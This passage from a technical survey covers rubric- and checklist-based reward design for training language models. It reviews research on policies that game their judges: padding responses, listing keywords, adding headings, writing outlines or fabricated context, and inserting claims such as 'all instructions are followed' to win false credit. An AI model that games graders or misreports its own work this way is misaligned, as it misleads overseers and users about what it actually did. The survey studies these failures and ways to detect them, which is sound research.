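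Finally, a judge can take the prompt, the response and a criterion in ordinary language, and decide whether the response meets the criterion. The criterion can be anything a person could write down, including "explains why, rather than only naming a cause". However, this method can require many calls to the judge. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 responses per prompt and their lists average 7.5 items, so testing each item separately takes about 120 calls per prompt. Judges also make mistakes, which a model can learn to exploit during training. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a common mistake in which a criterion requires two things and the judge gives credit for only one, for example when a response mentions a bridge's flexible deck but not its solid girders.

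### Naming a topic and stating a claim

The bridge responses show how much the choice of test matters. Suppose that the keywords for the four points are "wind", "twist", "flexible" with "girder", and "wind-tunnel". A second grader gives credit only when the response states the point as a claim:

| Response | Keyword score | Stated-claim score | Advantage, keywords | Advantage, stated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
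| A (sound) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| B (hollow) | 0 | 0 | −1.68 | −0.98 |
| C (keyword list) | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | −0.98 |
| D (padded) | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.26 |

B fails both tests. C gets full marks on the keyword test and none on the other, because it contains every keyword but states none of the points. With the keyword reward, GRPO would reinforce C five times as strongly as A. The policy could then learn to write lists of likely terms, which is easier than explaining anything.

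The stated-claim reward corrects this. It is the first reward in this example to separate A from both B and C while also reflecting that D covers more than A. It gives no credit for A's brevity, so D still scores higher despite its padding.

### The coverage formula

To turn the separate results into a reward, let g_k be 1 if criterion k holds for the response and 0 otherwise, and let w_k be its weight. If all the weights are positive, coverage is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

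$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Ryu and colleagues call this recall. Mahmoud and colleagues give a more general version that also covers negative weights:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Suppose the bridge list gives each of its four points a weight of 1 and adds a fifth criterion, "blames an earthquake", with a weight of −1. Response A states three points and avoids the error, so it scores (3 + 1)/5 = 0.8. A response that states all four points but blames an earthquake gets the same score. Response B states none of the points but still scores 0.2 because it doesn't blame an earthquake.

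The apparent flaw in B's 0.2 doesn't affect the comparison within a GRPO group, because the numerator is the plain sum of w_k g_k plus a constant (the total size of the negative weights), which drops out of the advantages. The constant does matter if developers compare the score with a fixed cut-off. Li and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.6 to choose example answers for fine-tuning, though they use only positive weights.

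Negative criteria have not helped much. Li and colleagues found that adding them to training lowered the score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge's low accuracy in grading these criteria. Gunjal and colleagues got 37.2% on a sample of HealthBench with or without negative criteria, and suggest that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

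The wording of the pitfalls may be another reason. Gunjal and colleagues say they word pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and give them a weight of +0.9. But they instruct the model that writes the lists to begin pitfalls with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". If an item such as "Does not mention the risks" kept that wording and had a positive weight, the policy would get credit for leaving out the risks.

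### Gains from training on lists

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tried two ways of scoring. In the explicit version, the judge marks each item separately and the coverage formula combines the marks, with weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. In the implicit version, which doesn't compute coverage, the judge reads the whole list and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall.

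In a separate experiment, they trained on HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no list or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| List written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| List written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| List written by people | 34.8% |

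The list and the reference answer both help, and a model with a reference answer wrote lists about as useful as the human ones. A stronger model can partly make up for a missing reference answer. The score was 34.2% when GPT-4o wrote the lists without one. In the main experiments, the implicit version improved on the plain rating by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but perhaps more convincing, because HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics and the same model judged them in training and testing.

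Viswanathan and colleagues use their checklists in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF). The policy writes two responses to each instruction, and a judge scores both from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, averaging 25 samples to reduce noise. If a program can test an item exactly, its result (0 or 100) is averaged with the judge's score. The response with the higher weighted average across items is treated as the better one. Training then uses DPO on the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item.

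They compared this with two other ways of choosing the better response, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each time. Skywork is a learned reward model:

| Training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
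| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The second row matters most because it uses the same judge with the same number of samples. Training on the judge's scores without a checklist made the policy slightly worse on all four tests. One example suggests why. The prompt asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and one response was a jumble of several languages. The judge gave it 100 without the checklist and 0 with it. The program that tested one of the checklist items also gave it 100. Skywork did better than checklists on the two tests of general conversation, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result.

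On FollowBench's content constraints, which limit what an open-ended answer must cover, checklists raised the score from 60.0 to 66.4, while Skywork lowered it to 52.8. Of these results, this one comes closest to measuring required content. But scoring the responses took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs with 25 samples per item. Using five samples reduced this to 40 hours, with less consistent gains.

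RubricHub produced the largest gains, partly because its training started from a model with no instruction tuning. Its reward is plain coverage. A program marks each criterion yes or no where possible, and a judge model, gpt-oss-120B, marks the rest. Reinforcement learning on this reward raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 22.8 to 66.2 on HealthBench, where Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scores 46.7 without written reasoning. Fine-tuning on selected GPT-5.1 responses before reinforcement learning raised the final score to 69.3.

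The elaborate construction of the lists accounts for only a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning. Lists that a single model wrote in one step raised the score to 60.9, achieving nearly nine tenths of that gain. The sample responses and principles raised it to 63.8, merging lists from several models to 65.0, and the harder criteria to 66.2. In another comparison, Li and colleagues kept the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* and replaced only the lists, which raised the score from 47.7 to 62.1. Newer models wrote the replacement lists, so this gain can't all be due to the procedure.

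### Dividing the work between code and a judge

A list of requirements often mixes items that a program can test with items that need a judge. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured what each kind of test contributes. Their training set has about 22,000 instructions, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Python code tests length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges the rest, such as style and content. Each part gives 1 if the response meets all the constraints it checks and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two.

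They trained the fine-tuned Tulu 3 model, in its version from before preference training, with GRPO, and then removed parts of the reward. CFBench covers a wider range of constraints than IFEval:

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Code and judge | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Judge only, code constraints ignored | 76.2 | 73.0 |
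| Code only, other constraints ignored | 74.7 | 59.0 |

Without the judge, the IFEval score fell from 84.5 to 74.7 and the CFBench score from 72.0 to 59.0. The CFBench score was lower than before training, so code alone improved the constraints it could test at the expense of others. But the model also had less to learn from in this run, because about 78% of the constraints in the training set need a judge. Using the judge without the code caused only a small loss.

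Most of these items are still constraints rather than required content. But the full reward raised the model's score from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2, which has no added constraints. By contrast, Pyatkin and colleagues saw a large fall on the same benchmark after training a later version of Tulu 3 on checkers alone.

Even on eight GPUs, the judge took about 180 seconds per batch, or roughly 80% of each training step. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to imitate it. The new judge took about 120 seconds on one GPU, and the policy trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval and 70.0 on CFBench.

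### Splitting points and giving partial credit

The third point on the bridge list combines two facts, that the deck was flexible and that it had solid side girders. A response with only the first fact gets either a quarter of the score or nothing, depending on the judge. Splitting the point removes this ambiguity, but the deck's design then counts for two fifths of the score instead of a quarter, unless the writer gives each of the two new points half the weight of the others.

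Splitting can also go too far. If "The wind twisted the deck" were split into "mentions the wind" and "mentions twisting", C would pass both. Even with an excellent judge, a list split as finely as possible is close to a keyword test. *PanCanBench* requires each item to be a complete sentence, which helps prevent this as long as the sentence states a claim and not just a topic.

The alternative to splitting is partial credit. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives 1 for a met criterion, 0.5 for a partly met one if the criterion allows partial credit, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. In its worked example, a response fully met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, for a score of 35.71 out of 100. The score would be 14.29 if partly met criteria earned nothing and 57.14 if they earned full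 credit. A judge's habits on borderline cases could therefore affect the reward more than real differences between responses do.

The same scoring rule raises negative totals to zero. That is reasonable for reporting results, but in a training reward it would give a response with a few serious errors the same score as one with many.

Yes/no marks are simpler than a scale from 0 to 100, and Li and colleagues chose them to make training more stable. Viswanathan and colleagues use the scale. The two projects' results don't show which is better, because they also differ in models, data and training algorithm.

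Designers must also choose whether a response has to meet the whole list to earn any reward. If it does, only D earns a reward in the bridge example. The advantages are 1.73 for D and −0.58 for each of the others, so A, which lacks only the inessential point about wind tunnels, does no better than B. Partial credit avoids this but can be too lenient. In the bicarbonate example, Gunjal and colleagues tell the list-writing model that a response without an essential item is invalid. But under their explicit weights, a response that omits the recommended dose and meets every other item still earns 4.3 of 5.3 points, or 81%.

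A reward could combine the two approaches by requiring the essential items and giving partial credit for the rest. Dropping the rest seems to lose useful information. When Gunjal and colleagues trained on the essential items alone, their model scored 34.9% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% when they used the full list.

### Requirements that the list leaves out

Coverage is the same for any two responses that meet the same items, whatever else they contain. The slipped cable band is arguably more relevant to the bridge question than later wind-tunnel tests, but it isn't on the list, so explaining it doesn't raise the score. Nor is the score lowered by a false statement that no item covers. The reward measures content outside the list no better than a bullet checker would, so only the reference policy's habits or another part of the reward can protect the quality of that content.

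In their first experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that policies trained on checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. To prevent this, they added a requirement to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. The response must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a suitable tone.

Such a general item covers many failures at once, but it is vague and combines several conditions into one judgment. Someone has to think of each specific item in advance, though, so some methods keep adding items during training. Ryu and colleagues describe one such method, OnlineRubrics, which compares the current policy's responses with a control policy's at each step and writes new criteria from the differences. This can catch a failure that nobody expected, but only after it has appeared in the policy's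 responses and a model has identified it as a failure.

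## How content judges err and how training exploits the errors

The coverage formula treats the judge's marks as correct. If the judge credits a point that the response doesn't make, the reward rises as much as it would for a real one, and training makes such responses more likely. These false positives give the policy an easy way to raise its reward, so they matter more in training than overlooked points, which discourage some good responses.

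Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far training exploits content judges' errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts, with a single judge supplying the reward. At regular intervals, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also scored the policy's responses, but these scores did not enter the reward. The judge and the panel scored the same responses to the same prompts, using the same rubrics and formula, so any gap between their scores comes from the judging.

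### Agreement with a stronger panel

To choose the training judges, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates with the panel's majority vote. The candidates marked the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts:

| Judge | Medical: agreement | Medical: false positives | Science: agreement | Science: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
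| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

False positives are given as a share of all marks, and the remainder of each 100% is false negatives. For comparison, each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of marks.

GPT-4o-mini's agreement is 82.9%, but its error rate is much higher among the criteria it credits. The untrained policy scored about 0.25 with the panel on medical prompts, so this calculation assumes that 25 of every 100 criteria are met. GPT-4o-mini misses 6.8 of these and credits the other 18.2. It also credits 10.3 criteria that are not met, so about 36% of its credits are false. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives 18%.

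These two models became the weak and the strong training judge. GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper to run, which is one reason developers use judges like it.

### The exploitation rate

A rising reward mixes real improvement with false credit. Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two by looking only at criteria that the policy has just started to satisfy, according to the training judge.

They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the policy, every 25 training steps. At checkpoint t, let C_t be the set of newly credited criteria across all the prompts, meaning those that the judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. For each criterion k in this set, let u_k be 1 if all three panel members reject it, and 0 otherwise. With w_k as the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

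$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{k\in C_t}w_k\,u_k}{\sum_{k\in C_t}w_k}$$

Suppose the policy's answer to the bridge prompt earns credit only for the wind at one checkpoint, and for all four points at the next. The three new credits are for the twisting, the deck's design and the wind-tunnel testing. All three panel members accept the credit for the twisting and reject the one for the deck's design, while two reject the one for the wind-tunnel testing. With equal weights, the exploitation rate is 1/3, because the calculation includes only new credits and counts one as exploitation only if the whole panel rejects it.

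On 300 test prompts in each field, the rates were:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two thirds of new credit was for content that no panel member could find. This rate covers only new credit, so it doesn't measure how much of all credit was false. The weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. The rate could also rise if real gains had run out and the remaining changes in the judge's marks were mostly random, but random changes would not produce a steady climb.

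Training with the weak judge improved the policy, but some of the gain was later lost. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, which a different model graded, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.316 by step 450. A developer using the weak judge would have seen no reason to stop at step 200, because the training reward was still rising.

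Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. Under the weak judge, their medical exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact figures could shift with another random seed.

These findings depend on the panel being right. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its marks with those of medical and science experts, using about 3,200 marks in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well, scoring just over 80 in both fields. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

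The weak judge therefore looks less bad when measured against human experts than against other language models. Macro-F1 and simple agreement are different scales, but part of the panel's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B may come from tendencies the models share. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a lower bound because they require a unanimous rejection, but that holds only if those rejections are correct, and some will not be. The expert check also used responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so it doesn't show how well the panel grades responses from a policy that has learned to exploit a judge.

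### Three kinds of false credit

To find out what the judges were getting wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 every case of exploitation in the four runs, 53,447 in all. For each, it saw the criterion and the explanations from the training judge and the panel, and wrote one sentence about the structure of the error without mentioning the subject. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three types. The examples here are invented:

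| Type of error | Criterion | What the response says | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | The deck first moved up and down and then twisted | "The deck began to twist." | 36.0% |
| Crediting what is only implied | Engineers tested later bridges in wind tunnels | "Engineers learned a great deal from the collapse." | 34.6% |
| Matching the topic or a related idea | The solid girders caught the wind | "The solid girders added to the deck's weight." | 29.4% |

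Nearly all the errors on compound criteria involve a criterion that joins two conditions. The rest involve lists, such as when a criterion requires three causes and the judge accepts two. Splitting compound criteria might prevent these errors, but they make up little more than a third of all errors.

When a judge credits something implied, it fills in the missing statement itself. A reader who knows the history will assume that what the engineers learned led to wind-tunnel tests, and a judge can make the same assumption. About half the errors of this type are slightly different, because the response makes the main claim but omits a reason or qualification that the criterion requires.

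Topic matching is the error that would help Response C, the keyword list. A judge that made this error on every point would give C full marks, as the keyword test did. In fewer cases, the judge accepts a specific idea that is related to the required one but different.

The judges made these errors even though the grading prompt clearly told them to consider every part of a criterion and to mark it unmet if any part was missing. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of limits common to rubric judging in general. Two judges are a small sample for that conclusion, and some of the similarity may come from the model that sorted the errors. Still, the steady mix suggests that the policy was producing more of the kinds of responses that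 the judge already misgraded, rather than exploiting new kinds of errors.

### Responses that declare their own success

A policy can also exploit a judge more openly by writing that its response meets the requirements. Early in the *AdvancedIF* experiments on training Llama 4 Maverick with rubrics (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", and the judge gave it credit.

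One sample prompt asks for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party, with only five exclamation points. The policy trained with an ordinary judge wrote an invitation, counted its exclamation points, announced a correction and rewrote it, repeating this until the text broke off. The policy trained with a better judge just wrote the invitation.

He et al. trained the better judge on marks and explanations from human annotators. Training raised its F1 score for agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as the 0.723 of o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They also added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and its last sentence must be complete.

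He and colleagues report that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with sample responses and give no rate. The criteria may also have worked well because a response had to meet every criterion to receive any reward, so a single self-evaluation could lose it the whole reward. Under the coverage formula, if the bridge list had the same two additions and all six items had equal weight, a response with a self-evaluation would lose only a sixth of the score. A policy could still gain overall if the self-evaluation brought it false credit for two other points.

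Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, report how common such claims can become. They compared two ways of preparing a policy for reinforcement learning on science questions. In ordinary fine-tuning, a larger teacher model saw each question's rubric and wrote answers designed to score well, which the policy learned to imitate. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the policy wrote its own responses and learned to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher that had the rubric. They then trained both policies with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B as the judge.

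After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of responses from the fine-tuned policy and 1.7% from the distilled one. One prompt was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The fine-tuned policy's response contained claims that it had presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response 1.000 and gave the distilled policy's response, which contained actual formulas, 0.648.

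This kind of false credit also weakens the training signal. At step 600, the judge gave full marks to all eight responses in 41.2% of the fine-tuned policy's groups, so their rubric scores didn't differ within those groups.

The two policies probably differ because of what they had imitated. The teacher was instructed not to mention the rubric, but *OPD Before RL* suggests that the teacher's answers may still have contained claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified. Consistent with this explanation, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that training first exploits the error with the highest product of two rates, how often the policy already triggers it and how often the judge accepts it.

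Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested directly whether a judge's bias toward self-praise harms a policy. They added 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response praised itself, and in other runs did the same for features such as particular words or formats. In six of eight settings, the policy learned the feature while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. Training on medical prompts raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. Because the researchers added the bias themselves, they knew it caused the difference, though a real judge's bias may be weaker.

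### Making the judge quote its evidence

One remedy is to make the judge show where the response meets each criterion. *OPD Before RL* regraded the flagged responses this way. It gave the same judge new instructions to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met, and not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. A further check removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one.

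Suppose the hollow Response B had a fourth bullet, "All the causes are explained in full." A careless judge might credit several points because of that sentence. If the judge has to quote the words that explain what the girders did, it will find none.

Regrading halved the fine-tuned policy's score. The figures cover 4,096 responses, of which the phrase search had flagged 3,082, and the other responses kept their original scores:

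| Stage of scoring | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original marks | 0.8297 |
| Judge with new instructions | 0.4224 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.4040 |

The distilled policy's score only fell from 0.894 to 0.889 after regrading, so its small lead over the fine-tuned policy became very large.

About 96% of the drop came from the judge regrading the responses, and only 4% from checking the quotations afterwards. The judge received the instructions and the demand for quotations at the same time, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Having to find a quotation may have made the judge read more carefully, even though the later check rarely caught anything.

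A program can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the response, but the judge still has to decide whether it supports the criterion. A judge that matches topics could quote "The wind never twisted the deck" as evidence that the wind twisted the deck. *OPD Before RL* used quoted evidence to regrade finished responses, not as a training reward. A policy trained against it might learn to write quotable sentences that satisfy the judge without answering the question.

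The problem also persisted in another run, where the researchers asked the teacher for a complete answer based on the rubric without telling it to maximize the score. The fine-tuned policy learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, but did neither. The judge gave this response 30 out of 30. By step 896, a rule for detecting lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Some flagged responses may have been legitimate advice, so the regraded score is better evidence than the share flagged.

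### Headings and bullets that raise the score

A judge may also score the same answer higher when it looks more organized. If it does, a reward meant to measure content partly rewards structure again.

In the blog post *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) reports accidentally finding a model that had learned to exploit its judge's errors. One of 16 training runs used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o comparing each answer to the known one. On 150 questions from SimpleQA, another factual test not used in training, the share of answers GPT-4o judged correct rose from 5.3% before training to 31.3% after. The share containing the reference answer or its significant words fell from 8.0% to 6.7%. The model had started writing longer responses with headings, bullets, bold text and sections labeled "Key context", some of which were fabricated.

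To test whether the format was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add structure to the answers without changing what they said, and had the same judge mark them again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when a different model did the reformatting. Answers from two other training runs, which had shown no sign of the problem, gained 11.3 and 12.0 points from GPT-4o's reformatting. The exploiting model gained 10.0 points on SimpleQA but lost 4.0 on HotpotQA, perhaps because its style already suited the judge.

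Repeating the judgment would not have exposed the error. GPT-4o marked the exploiting model's SimpleQA answers five more times, and the scores stayed between 32% and 34%. A judge can be consistently wrong, so averaging several of its marks removes random noise but not a bias they share.

This is one researcher's blog post with small samples. GPT-4o may have altered or added facts while reformatting, and the post doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer. With 150 questions, the rise from 5.3% to 17.3% is a change from 8 answers to 26, so a modest number of altered answers would matter. The mismatch between 31.3% and 6.7% is stronger evidence that the judge was wrong, because it doesn't depend on the reformatting.

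Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one for checking only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. The shorter prompt may well have helped, but the original judge was exploited in only one run of 16, so later runs without exploitation don't prove that the new judge is safe.

### Finding the stopping point without a panel

Developers could stop training when a panel's score stops rising, but that requires three expensive judgments for every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which is computed from the policy's own probabilities. It measures how much the policy's behavior still differs from how it would behave if it could see the rubric.

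At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric along with the prompt and writes K responses. It then scores each response twice, once with the rubric in view and once with the prompt alone. Both scores are average log-probabilities per token. If there are n prompts, the gap is

$$\Delta^{(t)}=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(y_{i,j})-\ell^{\text{rubric}}(y_{i,j})\Big]$$

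Here y_{i,j} is the j-th response to prompt i. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts with 10 responses each. The policy generated these responses when given the rubric, so they are usually more likely with it than without it, which makes the gap negative. If the average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap rises towards zero as the policy learns to write from the prompt alone what it would have written with the rubric.

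The responses written with the rubric make a useful target because they are much better by the panel's standard. Even the untrained policy scored 0.75 on medical prompts when it was given the rubric, about twice the highest score the policy reached without the rubric when trained with the weak judge. The responses written with the rubric also stayed good throughout training, so the gap could not have closed because the target got worse.

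In all four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). Two quantities that both rise during training will often correlate, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, both peaked partway through training, while the judge's own score kept rising until the end or nearly the end.

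A developer can therefore save checkpoints and keep the one where the gap is closest to zero. On medical prompts with the weak judge, this method picked the same checkpoint as the panel for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and one 75 steps earlier for the largest policy. It lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The improvement was small in these runs, but the method needs no second model.

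A developer can use the gap to detect when the policy has stopped learning from the rubric, but not to find flaws in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even a judge that applied the rubric correctly could reward answers that were worse overall.

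## Why coverage rewards lead to padding, and what length penalties do

A policy can earn reward by padding even if the judge applies every criterion perfectly. Coverage depends only on the required points a response contains, so extra text can raise the score but can't lower it.

To see this, take a response y and add one sentence, s. Suppose that every weight is positive and every criterion asks only whether the response contains something. The longer response still contains everything that y did, so no mark can change from 1 to 0:

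$$\text{coverage}(y+s)-\text{coverage}(y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\big[g_k(y+s)-g_k(y)\big]}{\sum_k w_k}\;\ge\;0$$

Adding s can lower coverage only if a criterion forbids something in s or if s takes back an earlier claim, which a policy has little reason to do. If the bridge list gives a negative weight to wrongly blaming an earthquake, a sentence that makes this mistake lowers coverage, but one about the bridge's nickname does not.

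Guessing therefore always raises the expected reward. Suppose that each sentence a policy writes has a 10% chance of stating any given required point. Its expected coverage after n sentences is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 34% after 4 sentences and 81% after 16. To reach 81% in 4 sentences, the policy would have to raise the chance per sentence from 10% to 34%. The reward is the same either way, and a policy can probably learn to write longer responses more easily than it can learn more about the subject.

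Filler that states no required point does not increase the reward. But GRPO applies the whole response's advantage to every sentence in it, so training also reinforces the twelve surplus sentences in the padded response D.

### Presence-based and absence-based criteria

Rubrics could prevent this with enough criteria about what a response should avoid, but most of their weight goes to what it should include. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into two groups. Presence-based criteria give credit for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while absence-based criteria give credit for avoiding something, such as a false statement or a fabricated detail. Presence-based criteria had 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria had 8.6%, with the rest uncategorized.

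Training with their stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, on medical prompts improved almost only the presence-based part:

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
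| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can append to nearly any medical answer. Specific claims, which require knowledge of the subject, gained much less.

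The same three frontier models that made up the evaluation panel then compared the trained policy's responses with those of the model it started from. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. (The paper's table of counts, which leaves out ties, gives slightly higher figures, 86.3% and 82.2%.)

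The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated this on HealthBench, whose rubrics they had not used in training:

| Quality | Change on the medical prompts | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
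| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On HealthBench, the policy clearly improved by the benchmark's own rubrics, but judges who didn't see those rubrics rated its responses slightly worse overall. When rubric training raises scores on a rubric benchmark, part of the gain may therefore come from better coverage at the expense of other qualities.

The judges' instructions probably made the decline look larger than it was. The judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. The factual correctness scale was also based on the number of errors, so a response three times as long would score lower even if its claims were just as reliable. That seems to be roughly what happened. For a given prompt, responses that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the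 share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01).

Responses to the medical prompts grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Among responses to the same prompt, length correlated at 0.53 with meeting presence-based criteria and hardly at all with meeting absence-based ones. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, since length and coverage both rose during training. A causal test would require changing the balance of the rubric and training again, which they leave to future work. The choice of judge also affected length. With the same medical prompts and rubrics, responses became 2.8 times as long under the stronger judge and 4.1 times under the weaker one.

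### Lists of emotions and hedged searches

The same incentive exists in tasks with much shorter outputs. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a video and list the emotions a person shows. The reward compared the list with human labels and treated synonyms as the same emotion. An extra synonym therefore did not lower the reward, while a different emotion might match another label, and the model began to write long, redundant lists.

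To discourage this, they multiplied the reward by a factor below 1 whenever the model listed more words than the human label did. With n words in the model's list and m in the label, they tried three factors:

$$P_1=\frac{1}{n-m+1},\qquad P_2=\frac{m}{n},\qquad P_3=\frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

For a list of eight words and a label of four, these factors are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.67. All three stopped the overlong lists, and the model's score fell only from 68.39 to 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05 respectively, so the extra words had contributed very little. Lian and colleagues recommend P₂ or P₃ because P₁ made the reward deteriorate during training. P₃ is usually the mildest, but if the label has only one word, log m is zero and a second word in the list removes the whole reward.

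*CoRe* (Wen, Sun et al., 2026) describes a similar problem in video search. A model rewrites a user's search query based on the last video the user watched. Its reward rises when a relevance model scores the rewritten query as a better match for videos people clicked on than for videos they ignored. During a pilot, the rewritten queries grew longer while the reward kept improving, because the rewriting model had learned to hedge by adding phrases for several things the user might have meant.

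The relevance model slightly favors shared words, and the clicked videos covered more topics than the ignored ones, so the extra phrases raised the reward. Queries were also limited to 30 tokens. The relevance model scored only the text up to that limit, so it did not penalize queries for being cut off.

Wen and colleagues multiplied the reward by

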